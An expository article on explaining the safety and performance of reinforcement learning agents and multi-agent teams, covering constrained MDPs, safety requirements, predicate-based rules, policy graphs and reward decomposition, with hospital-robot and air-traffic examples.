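# Explaining the Safety and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents and Teams

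## Reinforcement learning, teams of agents, and what an explanation is for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to games, robots, drones, power grids and air traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes it as a framework for making a sequence of decisions when consequences are delayed and information is limited.

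Training usually produces a neural network, a large set of numbers that turns a description of the situation into an action. People did not write these numbers as rules and cannot read them as rules. The network's size only partly explains this. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study based on work by the Alan Turing Institute, the British air navigation provider NATS and the University of Exeter, treats the decisions of a network of about 8,320 numbers as opaque, even though that network is tiny by current standards.

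People who work with reinforcement learning agents want to know how well the agents perform and how far to rely on them to stay safe. Researchers in the field of explainable reinforcement learning try to give usable answers, both for single agents and for several acting together.

### One robot

Suppose a robot carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. Its *state* at each moment is its position, its battery charge and whether somebody is standing in the corridor ahead. In each state it chooses an *action*, such as moving forward, turning or waiting. It then receives a *reward*, perhaps 10 points for a delivery and a small deduction for every second on the way. The rule it uses to choose an action in each state is its *policy*. A policy is deterministic if it always gives the same action in the same state, and stochastic if it assigns each action a probability and the robot's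 action is drawn at random from those probabilities.

One run from pharmacy to ward is an episode, and the sum of the rewards along it is the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the agent's aim is a policy π with the highest expected return, written J(π).

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model made up of the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor and a table of probabilities P(s′|s, a), each giving the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Moving forward from the lift door might bring the robot into the corridor 95 times in 100 and leave it spinning its wheels the other 5. "Markov" means that these chances are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. If the wheels wear down over months and the state doesn't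 include wear, the model is wrong and calculations based on it will be wrong too.

The agent can learn without knowing the probabilities. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate a little after every step. Suppose the estimate for "forward" is 5. The robot moves forward, loses 1 point, and lands in a state whose best action has an estimate of 8. With γ at 0.9, this step gives a new estimate of −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot moves the old estimate a tenth of the way to the new one, from 5 to 5.12. After enough corrections, the robot can take the action with the highest estimate. If the hospital has too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

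### Why a high return is weak evidence of safety

Suppose the robot has two routes, a main corridor that earns a return of 10 per run and a longer service passage that earns 9. The robot bumps into somebody once in every 1,000 runs along the corridor and never in the passage. To discourage collisions, an engineer deducts 100 points for each one. This lowers the corridor's average return to 9.9, which is still well above the passage's 9, so a well-trained agent takes the corridor every time. The agent gets the best available return, but a hospital with fifty robots each making twenty runs a day averages one collision a day.

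Nobody could spot the problem from the score either, because a robot that never touches anybody but loses a tenth of a point for slow lifts also averages 9.9.

Raising the deduction above 1,000 points makes the agent switch to the passage, but the engineer can find that threshold only by already knowing the collision rate and the value of the time saved. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in general, a weighted sum of reward and penalties needs tuning and does not guarantee that the policy stays within any limit. The air traffic agent has this kind of reward, which combines separation between aircraft, adherence to the planned route and restraint in issuing commands. Different weightings produce agents that behave noticeably differently.

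The *constrained MDP* keeps the two counts apart. Beside the reward it has one or more *cost* functions, each recording breaches of one safety requirement; for the robot, a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Each cost adds up over an episode just as reward does, giving an expected cost J_c(π), and each has a limit d. The task becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

If the hospital tolerates one collision in 2,000 runs, the best policy is to take the corridor on a randomly chosen half of the runs, for an average of 9.5 points before any deduction. No fixed penalty makes this policy the only best choice. With a penalty below 1,000 points the agent always prefers the corridor, above 1,000 it never does, and at exactly 1,000 every mixture scores the same. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the underlying result to the mathematician Eitan Altman, who showed in 1999 that the best policy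 under constraints may have to be random. Such a policy is awkward to explain, because if a nurse asks why the robot came down the corridor today, the correct answer may be that it chose at random.

Many training algorithms handle the limit by adjusting the penalty during training. They start with some penalty λ per unit of cost, train the policy a little, measure the cost, and then change λ in proportion to J_c − d, so that λ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. For the robot, λ would fluctuate around 1,000, which is the reward the hospital gives up for each collision it avoids.

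A constrained MDP usually limits the average cost over runs, so an individual run can exceed the limit. Discounting also makes late failures count for less. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the cost of a failure, scored 1 when it happens, as "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts for only 0.13, so a policy that meets a limit of 1 in 2,000 could be hitting people once in about 270 runs, if its collisions come that late. An average also treats one grave injury the same as many minor ones with the same total cost. Some researchers therefore constrain the tail of the distribution, for instance the mean cost over the worst 5 per cent of runs, and others require the cost to stay below a bound at every step.

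### Assurance and explanation

Including a limit in the training objective steers training toward respecting that limit, but doesn't guarantee that the finished network will stay within it. Kushwaha and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms may respect constraints only approximately. Establishing whether the network stays within the limit is the purpose of assurance, which is different from explanation.

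In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published guidance that defines learning assurance and explainability separately. Learning assurance is the planned and systematic work that justifies confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the learned system meets its requirements and copes with conditions it did not encounter in training. Explainability is the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time.

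A system can have assurance without explanation, or explanation without assurance. Two common tools in safety work, temporal logic and model checking, can provide assurance alone. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about order in time, such as "the robot never enters the operating wing until the door light is green". In *model checking*, a program goes through all the states of a model and computes whether, or with what probability, such a statement holds. This is like working through every possible game of noughts and crosses, whereas testing is like playing a few hundred. A model checker might work through forty million states of a hospital model and return a collision probability of 0.0004 per shift. That number is correct if the model is, but a nurse can't use it to find out why the robot has stopped in the doorway.

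The reverse case, a clear but false explanation, is more dangerous because people think they understand the robot. For example, its screen might read "slowing down: person ahead" whenever it slows near a patient, when the network has actually learned to react to handrails, because patients nearly always walked beside one in training. The message fits almost every run that anyone has watched, but in a lobby without handrails the robot does not slow down for patients. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) calls such learned shortcuts "Clever Hans" biases, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's face. The paper recommends explanation methods for finding these biases, but warns that several popular methods produce illusions of their own.

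A third possibility is that the explanation is accurate but the policy is bad. If the reward gives too little weight to a rare and critical situation, the agent will consistently act wrongly in that situation, and the air traffic case study points out that explanation methods alone will struggle to reveal this error. They would accurately show an agent pursuing the goals its designers gave it. For reasons like these, EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, lists assurance and explainability as separate themes but asks authorities to consider them together.

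The case study leaves open what to do when there is strong evidence of good performance but nobody can explain the individual decisions. EASA's 2024 guidance offers a practical answer of sorts. It accepts that engineers may not always be able to explain a black-box system well enough, and it treats the remaining risk as something to mitigate separately. One possible mitigation is a shield, a component that blocks any action whose risk is above a threshold.

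### Several agents

The model grows quickly when the hospital has four robots instead of one. The state has to describe all four, and what happens next depends on the *joint action*, the combination of what each robot does. If each robot has five actions, four robots have 625 joint actions and ten robots have nearly ten million. This growth is the main reason methods that work for one agent may fail for a team. Some members of the team may also be people, whose behaviour the designers can model but cannot change by training.

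A *centralized policy* is a single policy that takes the whole state as input and chooses the joint action. With *decentralized policies*, each robot has its own policy and acts on its *observation*, a partial and perhaps noisy view of the state. A robot working alone also has only a partial view, since it cannot see round corners. Robots in a team may exchange messages, and if they have learned their own code, the messages may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

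Poupart and colleagues distinguish three kinds of training for teams of agents. Centralized training uses the full state and the joint action, decentralized training has each agent learn from its own observations, and hybrid training combines the two. One hybrid, centralized training with decentralized execution, uses global information during training but gives each agent only its local view when it later acts.

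That arrangement makes the agents' behavior easy to explain wrongly. Suppose robot 1 waits at a junction just before robot 3 comes round the corner. Robot 1 could not see robot 3 and had no message from it. It waited because waiting there had earned reward in training, when robot 3 often came by, and it will still wait when robot 3 takes another route. An observer watching a floor plan would naturally report that robot 1 waited because robot 3 was coming. An explanation of a decentralized policy has to keep to what the agent could observe, or it will lead users to expect coordination that is not there.

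Safety requirements can also apply to the team as a whole. For example, two robots may stop in places that are harmless individually but together block a fire door. Cost functions that evaluate each robot separately would not record this. Kushwaha and colleagues list this coupling of constraints between agents among the difficulties of safe multi-agent learning, which they describe as a young field with many open problems.

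### Kinds of explanation

A *local explanation* gives the reason for one decision in one state, for example that the robot turned left because a trolley blocked the corridor. A *global explanation* describes the whole policy, for example that the robot tends to use the corridor at night and the service passage during visiting hours. A user who has a correct local explanation may still predict the robot's behaviour badly in other states, and a correct global explanation may leave out the unusual case that the user has just seen.

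Explanations also differ in when they enter the system. An *intrinsic* explanation is built into the policy. For example, designers may train a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow to the action, and use the tree itself to choose the agent's actions. Designers add a *post-hoc* explanation after training, and the original network still chooses the actions. The explanation may mark the inputs that most influenced a decision, or it may be a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the network. If that second model is a decision tree, it looks just like an intrinsic one, but it can disagree with the network, so its makers need to measure how often it does.

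Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the best current overview of the field, covering more than 250 papers dated up to 2024. The survey groups methods first by what they explain and then by how. It counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action, and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Policy explanations take the form of readable policies (54 works train one directly and 34 fit one to imitate an existing policy), summaries of behaviour, MDPs rewritten in terms people understand, or visual tools. For single actions, many methods rate the importance of each input, most often by colouring the parts of an image that mattered. Saulières attributes the neglect of sequences to the influence of earlier work on classifiers, which label one input at a time and so have no sequence to explain. Sequences matter for safety because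 a collision often results from several steps. The literature also offers limited evidence for choosing a method. Of the 238 papers squarely within the field, only 55 included a test on users and only 55 included a comparison with another explanation method.

Researchers disagree about whether to build explanations into teams of agents. Poupart and colleagues argue for explaining trained networks directly, because they think designs that are readable from the start often perform worse, cope poorly with many agents, and miss behaviour that emerges only from the interaction. Their position paper offers no experiment on the point. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence in favour of building explanations in. Each agent condenses its own observations and recent history into a handful of concepts. One part of the network weighs each concept against the wider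 situation, while another weighs concepts in pairs to pick up patterns of cooperation. An extra reward encourages agents to seek situations in which they predict the next concepts badly. Sun and colleagues report performance competitive with other methods in several environments, so a built-in explanation need not reduce performance much. However, performance scores cannot show whether people understand a learned concept in the same way the network uses it.

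### Three users and their decisions

How good an explanation is depends on who uses it and what they have to decide. EASA's 2024 guidance lists four groups who need explanations in aviation: people who develop a system, people who approve it, people who work with it, and people who later analyse what it did, such as accident investigators. Investigators want much the same inner detail as developers do, so three kinds of user are enough for most purposes: the operator, the developer and the safety assessor.

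The air traffic case study shows how far apart they are. It describes a hypothetical supervised trial in one sector of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The agent, which is still being researched in simulation, would watch live traffic and recommend turns and altitude changes to a human controller. Only the controller would speak to the pilots.

The controller is the *operator*, and has to decide within seconds whether to accept a recommendation, change it or override it. A short reason in the language of the job helps, preferably one that shows what would have changed the recommendation, such as "Turn this aircraft left because that one is closing from the right; if it were five nautical miles further away, no turn would be needed." More explanation is not always better, because reading it takes attention away from the traffic. Not every available signal should be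 shown, either. A sudden drop in the agent's running estimate of its future reward might serve as an alarm, but the estimate measures expected reward rather than danger, and the case study calls for testing it against real outcomes before anyone relies on it.

A *developer* decides what to change, if anything. An oddly sharp turn may result from how the reward weighs route-keeping against separation, rather than from the traffic at that moment. A local explanation of the turn would then mislead the developer about what to change. Developers can also use details that would only hinder a controller, such as which parts of the reward dominated, which inputs the network depends on, and how uncertain it was between actions.

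The *safety assessor*, here the Civil Aviation Authority together with the trial's oversight board, decides whether the system may operate, under what conditions, and when to stop it. The assessor judges a policy across all the traffic it may meet, so a persuasive explanation of one turn is of little use. Evidence has to connect the agent's behaviour to existing standards, so in the case study certified controllers grade the agent against the competencies they demand of human trainees. The evidence also has to include records of how the reward was developed and which traffic the training covered. An assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, usually brings this evidence together.

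The rules for that third decision are still being written. According to the case study, Britain has no established route for approving a reinforcement learning agent in live airspace. EASA's 2024 guidance dealt mainly with other kinds of machine learning and deferred reinforcement learning to a later issue. EASA (2026) released that issue as a proposal in June, with comments due by August 12. The proposal covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. When no controller is there to question a recommendation, the people who developed and approved the system are solely responsible for judging it.

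## Setting the questions, the safety requirement and the vocabulary

Before choosing a method, anyone who has to explain the hospital robot needs to find out what people will ask, write down what "safe" means for this robot, and agree on the words to use in the answers. Mistakes at this stage affect everything that follows. An engineer can calculate a risk perfectly for a badly worded requirement, and explanations cannot include a hazard that the vocabulary has no word for.

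### What people ask

Different questions need different evidence:

| Question | Example | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| What | What will it do if the lift is full? | How often it took each action in matching recorded states |
| When | When does it stop? | The recorded states in which it stopped, set against those in which it did not |
| Why | Why did it stop just now? | A deliberate change to the input that changes the action |
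| Why not | Why didn't it take the corridor? | The most similar states in which it does, or the predicted results of both routes |
| What if | What if a bed blocked the passage? | New runs in a simulator, or a calculation on a model |
| How safe | How likely is it to hit someone tonight? | The probability of breaking a stated safety requirement |
| How good | Does it do its job well? | The return, with deliveries and delays also counted separately |

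It is easy to confuse when a robot acts with why it acts. Recorded runs can show that the robot stops whenever a patient is near, but a robot reacting to handrails would leave much the same record if patients are usually near them. To find out why it stops, an engineer has to remove the handrail from the network's input, leave the patient in, and see whether the action changes.

Much of the research has concentrated on "why" questions. *Why?* (2021), which describes a tool for questioning reinforcement learning agents, cites an earlier finding that people ask intelligent systems "why" and "why not" more than anything else. Newer evidence suggests that people care more about other questions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work, and collected 1,893 questions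 that the participants would want to ask. The largest group of questions, 21.4 per cent, concerned details of how the robot carried out the task, while 12.6 per cent concerned its capabilities and 10.7 per cent how well it had performed. Participants also scored how important it was to them that a robot could answer each question. Questions about how the robot would cope with hypothetical situations and how it made sure its actions were correct scored highest, and "why" questions scored second lowest.

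The ranking warrants some caution because participants scored only the questions they had thought of themselves, the videos averaged about 35 seconds, and no participant was standing beside a robot that had just done something alarming. A nurse whose robot has stopped in a doorway may well want to know why. Still, the result is a good reason not to start with "why" by default, especially where safety is concerned.

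People's questions also varied with their experience of robots. Novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while people who knew robots asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions. Answering the factual questions requires only a good log, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to such records may make up the answers.

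It also helps to know what the person will do with the answer. *Questioning the AI* (2020) reports interviews with 20 design practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. One described a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users needed to know why a delivery would be late, because they could do nothing about a storm but might fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call. The paper's nine question types make a useful checklist, but they are meant for systems that make one prediction at a time. They cover performance but not how likely a long series of decisions is to end badly, which is the main question for the hospital.

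### From a wish to a requirement

Nobody can check whether a machine obeys "don't hit people" until someone decides what counts as hitting, over what period, and how small a chance of it is acceptable. A machine that moves among people can rarely reduce that chance to zero.

Suppose the hospital would tolerate one contact with a person per year. Its fifty robots make 365,000 runs in that time, so the threshold is 1 in 365,000 per run. Suppose also that the robot chooses an action once a second and that the software ends every run after ten minutes. The safety requirement is then:

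From every possible starting state, the probability that the robot touches a person within 600 steps is at most 1 in 365,000.

In symbols, for every starting state s,

Pr_π(contact within 600 steps | s) ≤ 1/365,000.

In temporal logic, the event in brackets is "eventually contact", with "eventually" limited to 600 steps. The subscript π shows that the probability is for a particular policy, so retraining the robot means checking again.

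Small changes to this wording allow dangerous policies. For example, the requirement "the chance of a collision at any step must be below 1 in 10,000" would permit a robot that hits somebody in about 94 per cent of eight-hour shifts. Each shift has 28,800 steps, and the robot's risk could be just under the limit at every one.

A horizon can also be too short. If the requirement covers only the next five seconds, a robot may pass the check and enter a narrow passage while a bed is approaching from the far end, twenty seconds away. By the time the collision falls within five seconds, the robot may not have enough room to turn or enough time to reverse.

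The phrase "from every state" matters because an average can hide a high risk from some states. Suppose the hospital had settled for a collision risk of 1 in 2,000, or 0.0005. Suppose also that 99 per cent of runs start at the pharmacy, with a risk of 0.0002, and the rest start in a crowded lift lobby, with a risk of 0.03. The average is just under 0.0005, so the policy would pass on average even though three in every hundred runs from the lobby end in a collision.

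Explanation tools can have loose wording built in. The tool in *Interactive Explanations* (2021) labels a bot's next transition "Dangerous" if it is more likely than not to lead to a negative state, and "Safe" otherwise. It would label a robot's next transition "Safe" even if the robot had a 49 per cent chance of running into someone.

A robot that never leaves its charger meets the safety requirement, so the hospital also needs a performance requirement, such as delivering 95 per cent of medicines within ten minutes. It has to check both requirements on the same policy. Otherwise a supplier could demonstrate safety with a slow policy and punctuality with a fast one.

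Even "contact" needs a definition. If it means that the switch in the front bumper has closed, a robot can hit people's heels with its trolley and still meet the requirement.

### Choosing the predicates

A *predicate* is a yes-or-no statement about a state in words that a user knows, such as "person near". A small test determines whether the predicate is true, for instance by checking whether the sensors report a person within two metres. Users or experts in the job usually supply the words, and an engineer writes the tests. Nurses, for example, know which differences matter on a ward but are unlikely to know which ones the robot can detect.

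Suppose the robot's policy is deterministic, and it stops for people walking towards it but drives past people walking away. If the vocabulary includes "person near" but nothing about direction, the records might contain 60 stops and 40 failures to stop under the same description. Readers would conclude that the robot is erratic. A deterministic policy can't mix actions in a single state, so the mixture shows that the vocabulary is too coarse. A stochastic policy might choose both actions in the same state, so the engineer would have to check the probabilities the network assigns in individual states.

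A missing predicate does not always make the robot's actions look inconsistent. If the robot drives at the same speed on wet and dry floors, its actions look consistent without a predicate for "floor wet", even though its stopping distance changes. The list of predicates therefore has to cover what affects the outcome as well as what affects the robot's choices. Accident reports are a better source than the robot's behaviour for finding the factors that affect the outcome.

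### From recorded states to a rule

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, showed how to use predicates to answer questions from people who work alongside a robot. Their system handles several kinds of robot controller, including deep reinforcement learning. To answer "when do you stop?", it collects the recorded states in which the robot stopped, translates them into predicates, and looks for the shortest description that covers those states and excludes the ones in which the robot did something else.

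Take three predicates for the hospital robot: person near, carrying load and battery low. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, in that order, gives eight combinations. The robot stops in four of them:

100, 101, 110 and 111.

That answer is clumsy when spelled out ("I stop when a person is near and I have no load and my battery is not low, or when…"). *Quine–McCluskey minimization*, a procedure originally used to simplify logic circuits, shortens it by merging combinations that differ in one digit. The first two combinations differ only in the battery, so the battery makes no difference there and they merge into 10–, where the dash means "either". The last two merge into 11– in the same way. These two results differ only in the load, so they merge into 1––. Only "person near" remains, so the robot's answer is "I stop when a person is near."

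The answer is short because the program has removed everything that made no difference. But each combination stands for many actual states. Suppose the robot stopped in 92 of the 100 recorded states covered by combination 101 and drove on in the other 8. A program that goes by the most frequent action counts 101 as a stopping combination, so its answer leaves out the eight exceptions that a safety assessor would most want to see.

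States that nobody has observed cause a different problem. Suppose the recorded runs never included a person near a loaded robot with a low battery (111). The program can treat this combination as a "don't-care", a case it may count either way, whichever gives the shorter rule. The rule is again "person near", which implies that the robot will stop in a situation nobody has observed. If the program instead counts 111 as a case where the robot doesn't stop, the rule becomes "a person is near, and either there is no load or the battery is not low". This implies that a loaded robot with a low battery will drive on even when a person is near. The records support neither prediction. An honest explanation would give the short rule and note that the records contain no case of this combination, but it would be better to do a test run that supplies one.

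### Learning the rules

In this method, somebody has to decide in advance what distance counts as "near". *Inductive logic programming*, a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples, can find such limits in the data. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to trained agents. Each recorded decision becomes an example containing the facts true at that moment, the action the agent took, and the actions it could have taken but didn't. A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. For agents fetching shelves in a simulated warehouse, one learned rule was to move forward when carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north, where the one-cell limit came from the data. People didn't have to write the rules, but they still had to choose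 the vocabulary by supplying predicates for shelves, goals, loads and other agents.

The learned rules are easy to read, but they describe the agents poorly in the warehouse. Veronese and colleagues measure an activation rate, the share of an agent's actions that the rules would also have produced. It rose from about 8 per cent early in training to a peak of almost 30 per cent. The rules captured loading a shelf much better than moving about. The paper gives a plausible explanation, which is that an agent can make three left turns instead of a right turn but has no substitute for loading.

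The measure also counts only one kind of error, when the agent braked although the rules did not call for it. It leaves out the occasions when the rules called for braking and the agent drove on, so a rule to always brake would score 100 per cent for braking. For a safety claim, the omitted errors are worse, so anyone using these rules should count them separately.

To see which predicates mattered, the researchers scrambled the values of one predicate at a time and measured how far the activation rate fell. In the warehouse, the predicate for other agents mattered least, and they suggest it could probably be removed. That may be reasonable for explaining deliveries, since the reward counts only deliveries. It would be a mistake for explaining collisions, because another robot in the way might affect only a handful of decisions a day, too few to noticeably change an average. In the study's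 second test, a game in which two agents keep an opponent away from a target, the predicate for the opponent mattered most.

### Policy graphs

A rule describes what the robot does in a state, and a *policy graph* also shows what tends to happen next. To build one, an engineer runs the trained policy, records each state, action and next state, sorts the states into groups, and counts the moves between groups. If the robot was in the group "person near, stopped" 200 times, and 50 of those times its next state was in "corridor clear, moving", the arrow from the first group to the second has a probability of 0.25. A reader can follow the arrows to see the likely course of a run.

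The difficult part is deciding which states belong together. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, started by grouping states in which the agent takes the same action. Their program then splits a group wherever a yes-or-no feature makes a large difference to the states' value, meaning the return that the agent expects from there. It measures the importance of a feature as

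(difference in average value with and without the feature) × √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of states in the group that have the feature. When no feature in any group exceeds a chosen limit, the program stops splitting and counts the transitions. In tests on an invented manufacturing task, the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion while the graphs stayed small. Given only a tenth of the states, the program still classified features as important or unimportant correctly over 93 per cent of the time. The method covers only deterministic policies, though, and its groups have numbers instead of names.

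The formula is awkward for safety because it gives less importance to conditions that occur in few states. Suppose that, among the states in which the hospital robot drives forward, the battery is low in 20 per cent and a person is near in 1 per cent, and that each of these lowers the value by 4 points. The battery's importance is 4 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 1.6, and the person's is 4 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.4. With a limit of 1, the program splits the group by battery but not by whether a person is near, so the states in which the robot drives on near a person remain part of a larger group.

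*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) extended policy graphs to stochastic policies and added verbal labels. It takes fewer than 500 recorded steps and clusters them into a tree. Cutting the tree nearer the top gives fewer, broader groups. CAPS chooses the cut using the sum of three penalties, for errors in the predicted values, for groups in which the agent's action is unclear, and for the number of groups. It applies the user's predicates only after choosing the cut, so poor predicates produce poor labels but do not distort the graph.

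CAPS includes a predicate in a group's label if it is true in more than a set share of the group's states. McCalmon and colleagues chose this rule because Hayes and Shah's method, as they applied it, kept only predicates that were true in every state, so one unusual state could remove a useful predicate. That method produced no explanation for one group of states in a pole-balancing task. A threshold solves this problem but drops rare facts, so "person near" would never appear in the label of a group where it is true 1 per cent of the time. CAPS also highlights "critical" groups, where the agent is surest of its action. An agent can be sure of a wrong action, so this highlighting does not replace the risk estimates that later methods attach to policy graphs.

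The labels help people. McCalmon and colleagues showed online workers a policy graph and a picture of a car that has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. The workers had to pick the group that matched the picture and then the agent's next action. With CAPS, 70 per cent of responses had both answers right, against 16 per cent for the next best kind of graph. The paper's abstract gives 80 against 10 per cent, but those figures cover only the 20 slowest responses for each method. The rival graphs had no written labels, so the study mostly measures the benefit of adding words, on one simple task.

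### Graphs for agents that work together

A graph of one robot in a team may need predicates about the others. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) tests this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The researchers trained agents for five kitchen layouts and described each state with ten predicates. Eight covered the agent's own situation, such as what it was holding and which way the onions were. The other two recorded what its partner was holding and where the partner stood. The researchers built graphs from 1,500 episodes per layout, with and without the partner predicates. They then used each graph to play in the agent's place, choosing actions according to the recorded frequencies. They considered a graph a reliable basis for explanations if it scored about as well as the agent.

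In the layout where neither cook can make soup alone, the graphs scored well only when they included the partner's position. In most other layouts they scored well without it, although including it often made the scores better or steadier. The paper's summary calls predicates about other agents crucial when a task requires collaboration, and the results support that if "requires" means that neither agent can complete the task alone.

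The ten predicates have up to eight values each and allow 37,324,800 combinations, far more than any set of recordings can cover. For an unfamiliar combination, the graph used the action from a recorded combination that differed in only one predicate. If there was none, it selected an action at random. This is reasonable in a kitchen game, but for the hospital robot the differing predicate might be "person near". The graph would then predict that the robot drives on with a person nearby because it does so in an empty corridor. For questions about an unfamiliar situation, the same study gives every action an equal probability. A user could easily read that as a fact about the robot, when it only reflects a lack of data.

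Comparing scores is also a weak test of whether the graph behaves like the agent. In two layouts, graphs that always took the most frequent action scored higher than the agents they were supposed to describe, and in another layout these graphs failed badly. The researchers recommend graphs that keep all the recorded frequencies, which tracked the agents more consistently. Even so, in their earlier work on pole balancing, a graph succeeded in 78.16 per cent of runs and the agent in 78.65 per cent, but the correlation between how the two moved the cart was only 0.26. An assessor should compare the graph's actions with the agent's in each state, as well as their final scores.

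The wrong predicate can also improve a graph's predictions. For example, adding "robot 3 approaching" to the vocabulary might improve predictions of when robot 1 waits at the junction, even though robot 1 cannot see robot 3 round the corner. Veronese and colleagues avoid this problem by defining predicates only on what each agent can observe.

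## Explaining how well a single agent performs

Suppose the supplier of the hospital robot reports a mean return of 9 points per run. The hospital can't tell from this mean whether the robot meets the requirement to deliver 95 per cent of medicines within ten minutes. One robot might earn 9 points on every run. Another might earn 10 points on nine runs out of ten and nothing on the tenth, because it gets stuck and never arrives. Both have a mean return of 9, but the second fails the requirement.

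### What to report besides the mean

The most useful figure for a nurse or ward manager is the success rate, given with the number of test runs. If the robot made 190 of 200 deliveries on time, its success rate was 95 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is about 91 to 97 per cent. The hospital would need more runs before it could say that the robot meets the requirement.

The test conditions matter as much as the number of runs, because an overall success rate can hide poor performance in one condition, just as the average collision risk hid the higher risk in the lift lobby. If the robot succeeds on 98 per cent of runs at night and 80 per cent during visiting hours, and five-sixths of the tests take place at night, the overall rate is still 95 per cent. A supplier should give a rate for each condition and list the conditions nobody tested. It should also describe the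 worst runs individually, since a medicine that arrives a minute late and one left in a lift overnight both count as one failure.

Training also causes variation, because it starts from random numbers and involves random exploration. The same program can produce a good network one day and a poor one the next. Suppose a supplier trains five networks in the same way and they earn mean returns of 9.4, 9.3, 9.2, 9.1 and 3.0. The average is 8.0, but none of the networks performs at that level, and a supplier who publishes only the best result will report 9.4. The hospital installs a single network, so the operator needs the test results for that network. Developers and assessors also need the spread of results across all five, because it indicates how performance could change when someone retrains the robot for a new building.

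Some researchers summarise training runs with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) uses it to compare modified game-playing agents with the originals, over three games and three training runs per setting. This is a reasonable way to check whether a modification usually preserves performance. For the five hospital networks, though, the interquartile mean is 9.2, which excludes the network that scored 3.0.

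An agent's estimate of its return can't replace test results. Towers recalls the fourth game that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. At move 79 the program estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent, but it lost. Many explanations of performance rely on such estimates. They can help show why an agent prefers one action to another, but they can't establish that the preference is good.

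### Splitting the reward into parts

A reward is often a sum of several parts that the designers have weighed against each other. In *reward decomposition*, the agent learns a separate estimate Q_c(s, a) for each part c, and the estimates add up to the usual one:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

Suppose the hospital robot is at a junction with people crossing ahead, and its estimates are these:

| | Delivery | Energy | Collision | Total |
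|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 6 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Wait | 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 2.3 |
| Wait minus move | −3 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +0.3 |

The robot waits because waiting scores 2.3 points and moving scores 2. Waiting saves 2.8 points on collisions but loses 3 on delivery, so avoiding collisions isn't enough to explain the choice. Waiting also uses less energy, and if both actions used the same amount, the robot would have moved.

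*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to find the reasons that matter, called the *minimal sufficient explanation*. The method adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 3 points, and then adds up the advantages, largest first, until their sum is greater than that total. Collision alone gives 2.8, which is too little, but collision and energy together give 3.3, which is enough.

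The explanation also has to show why the smaller advantage, energy, is necessary. Without it, the advantages add up to 2.8, so the program finds the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than 2.8. That set contains only delivery, at 3. The resulting explanation is that the robot waited because the savings on collisions and energy together outweigh the loss on delivery.

With only three parts, this explanation includes all of them. It is shorter than the full list when there are more parts, as in the video game Dota 2, where one agent's reward had over ten parts. If the hospital robot also had a reward for smooth driving that favoured waiting by 0.1 points, the explanation would omit that reward. If waiting were better in every part, the explanation would be empty because there would be no disadvantage to outweigh.

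An operator can use the sentence but could easily misread its numbers. Ignoring discounting, a collision estimate of −3 might mean a 3 per cent chance of losing 100 points or a 30 per cent chance of losing 10. The points also depend on the designers' weights, so doubling the penalty for energy use could change both the decision and the reasons for it. Separate estimates for the task and for risk avoid some of this confusion.

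The parts are only meaningful if they all describe the same future. After each step, the method updates each part towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺),

where r_c is that part's reward and a⁺ is the next action with the highest *total* estimate. An earlier method let each part assume its own favourite next action instead. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested that method in a small grid containing gold and treasure. The agent stopped next to the treasure and kept driving into a wall. Its gold estimate assumed that it would fetch the gold next, its treasure estimate assumed that it would take the treasure next, and the total counted both. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so the agent never took it.

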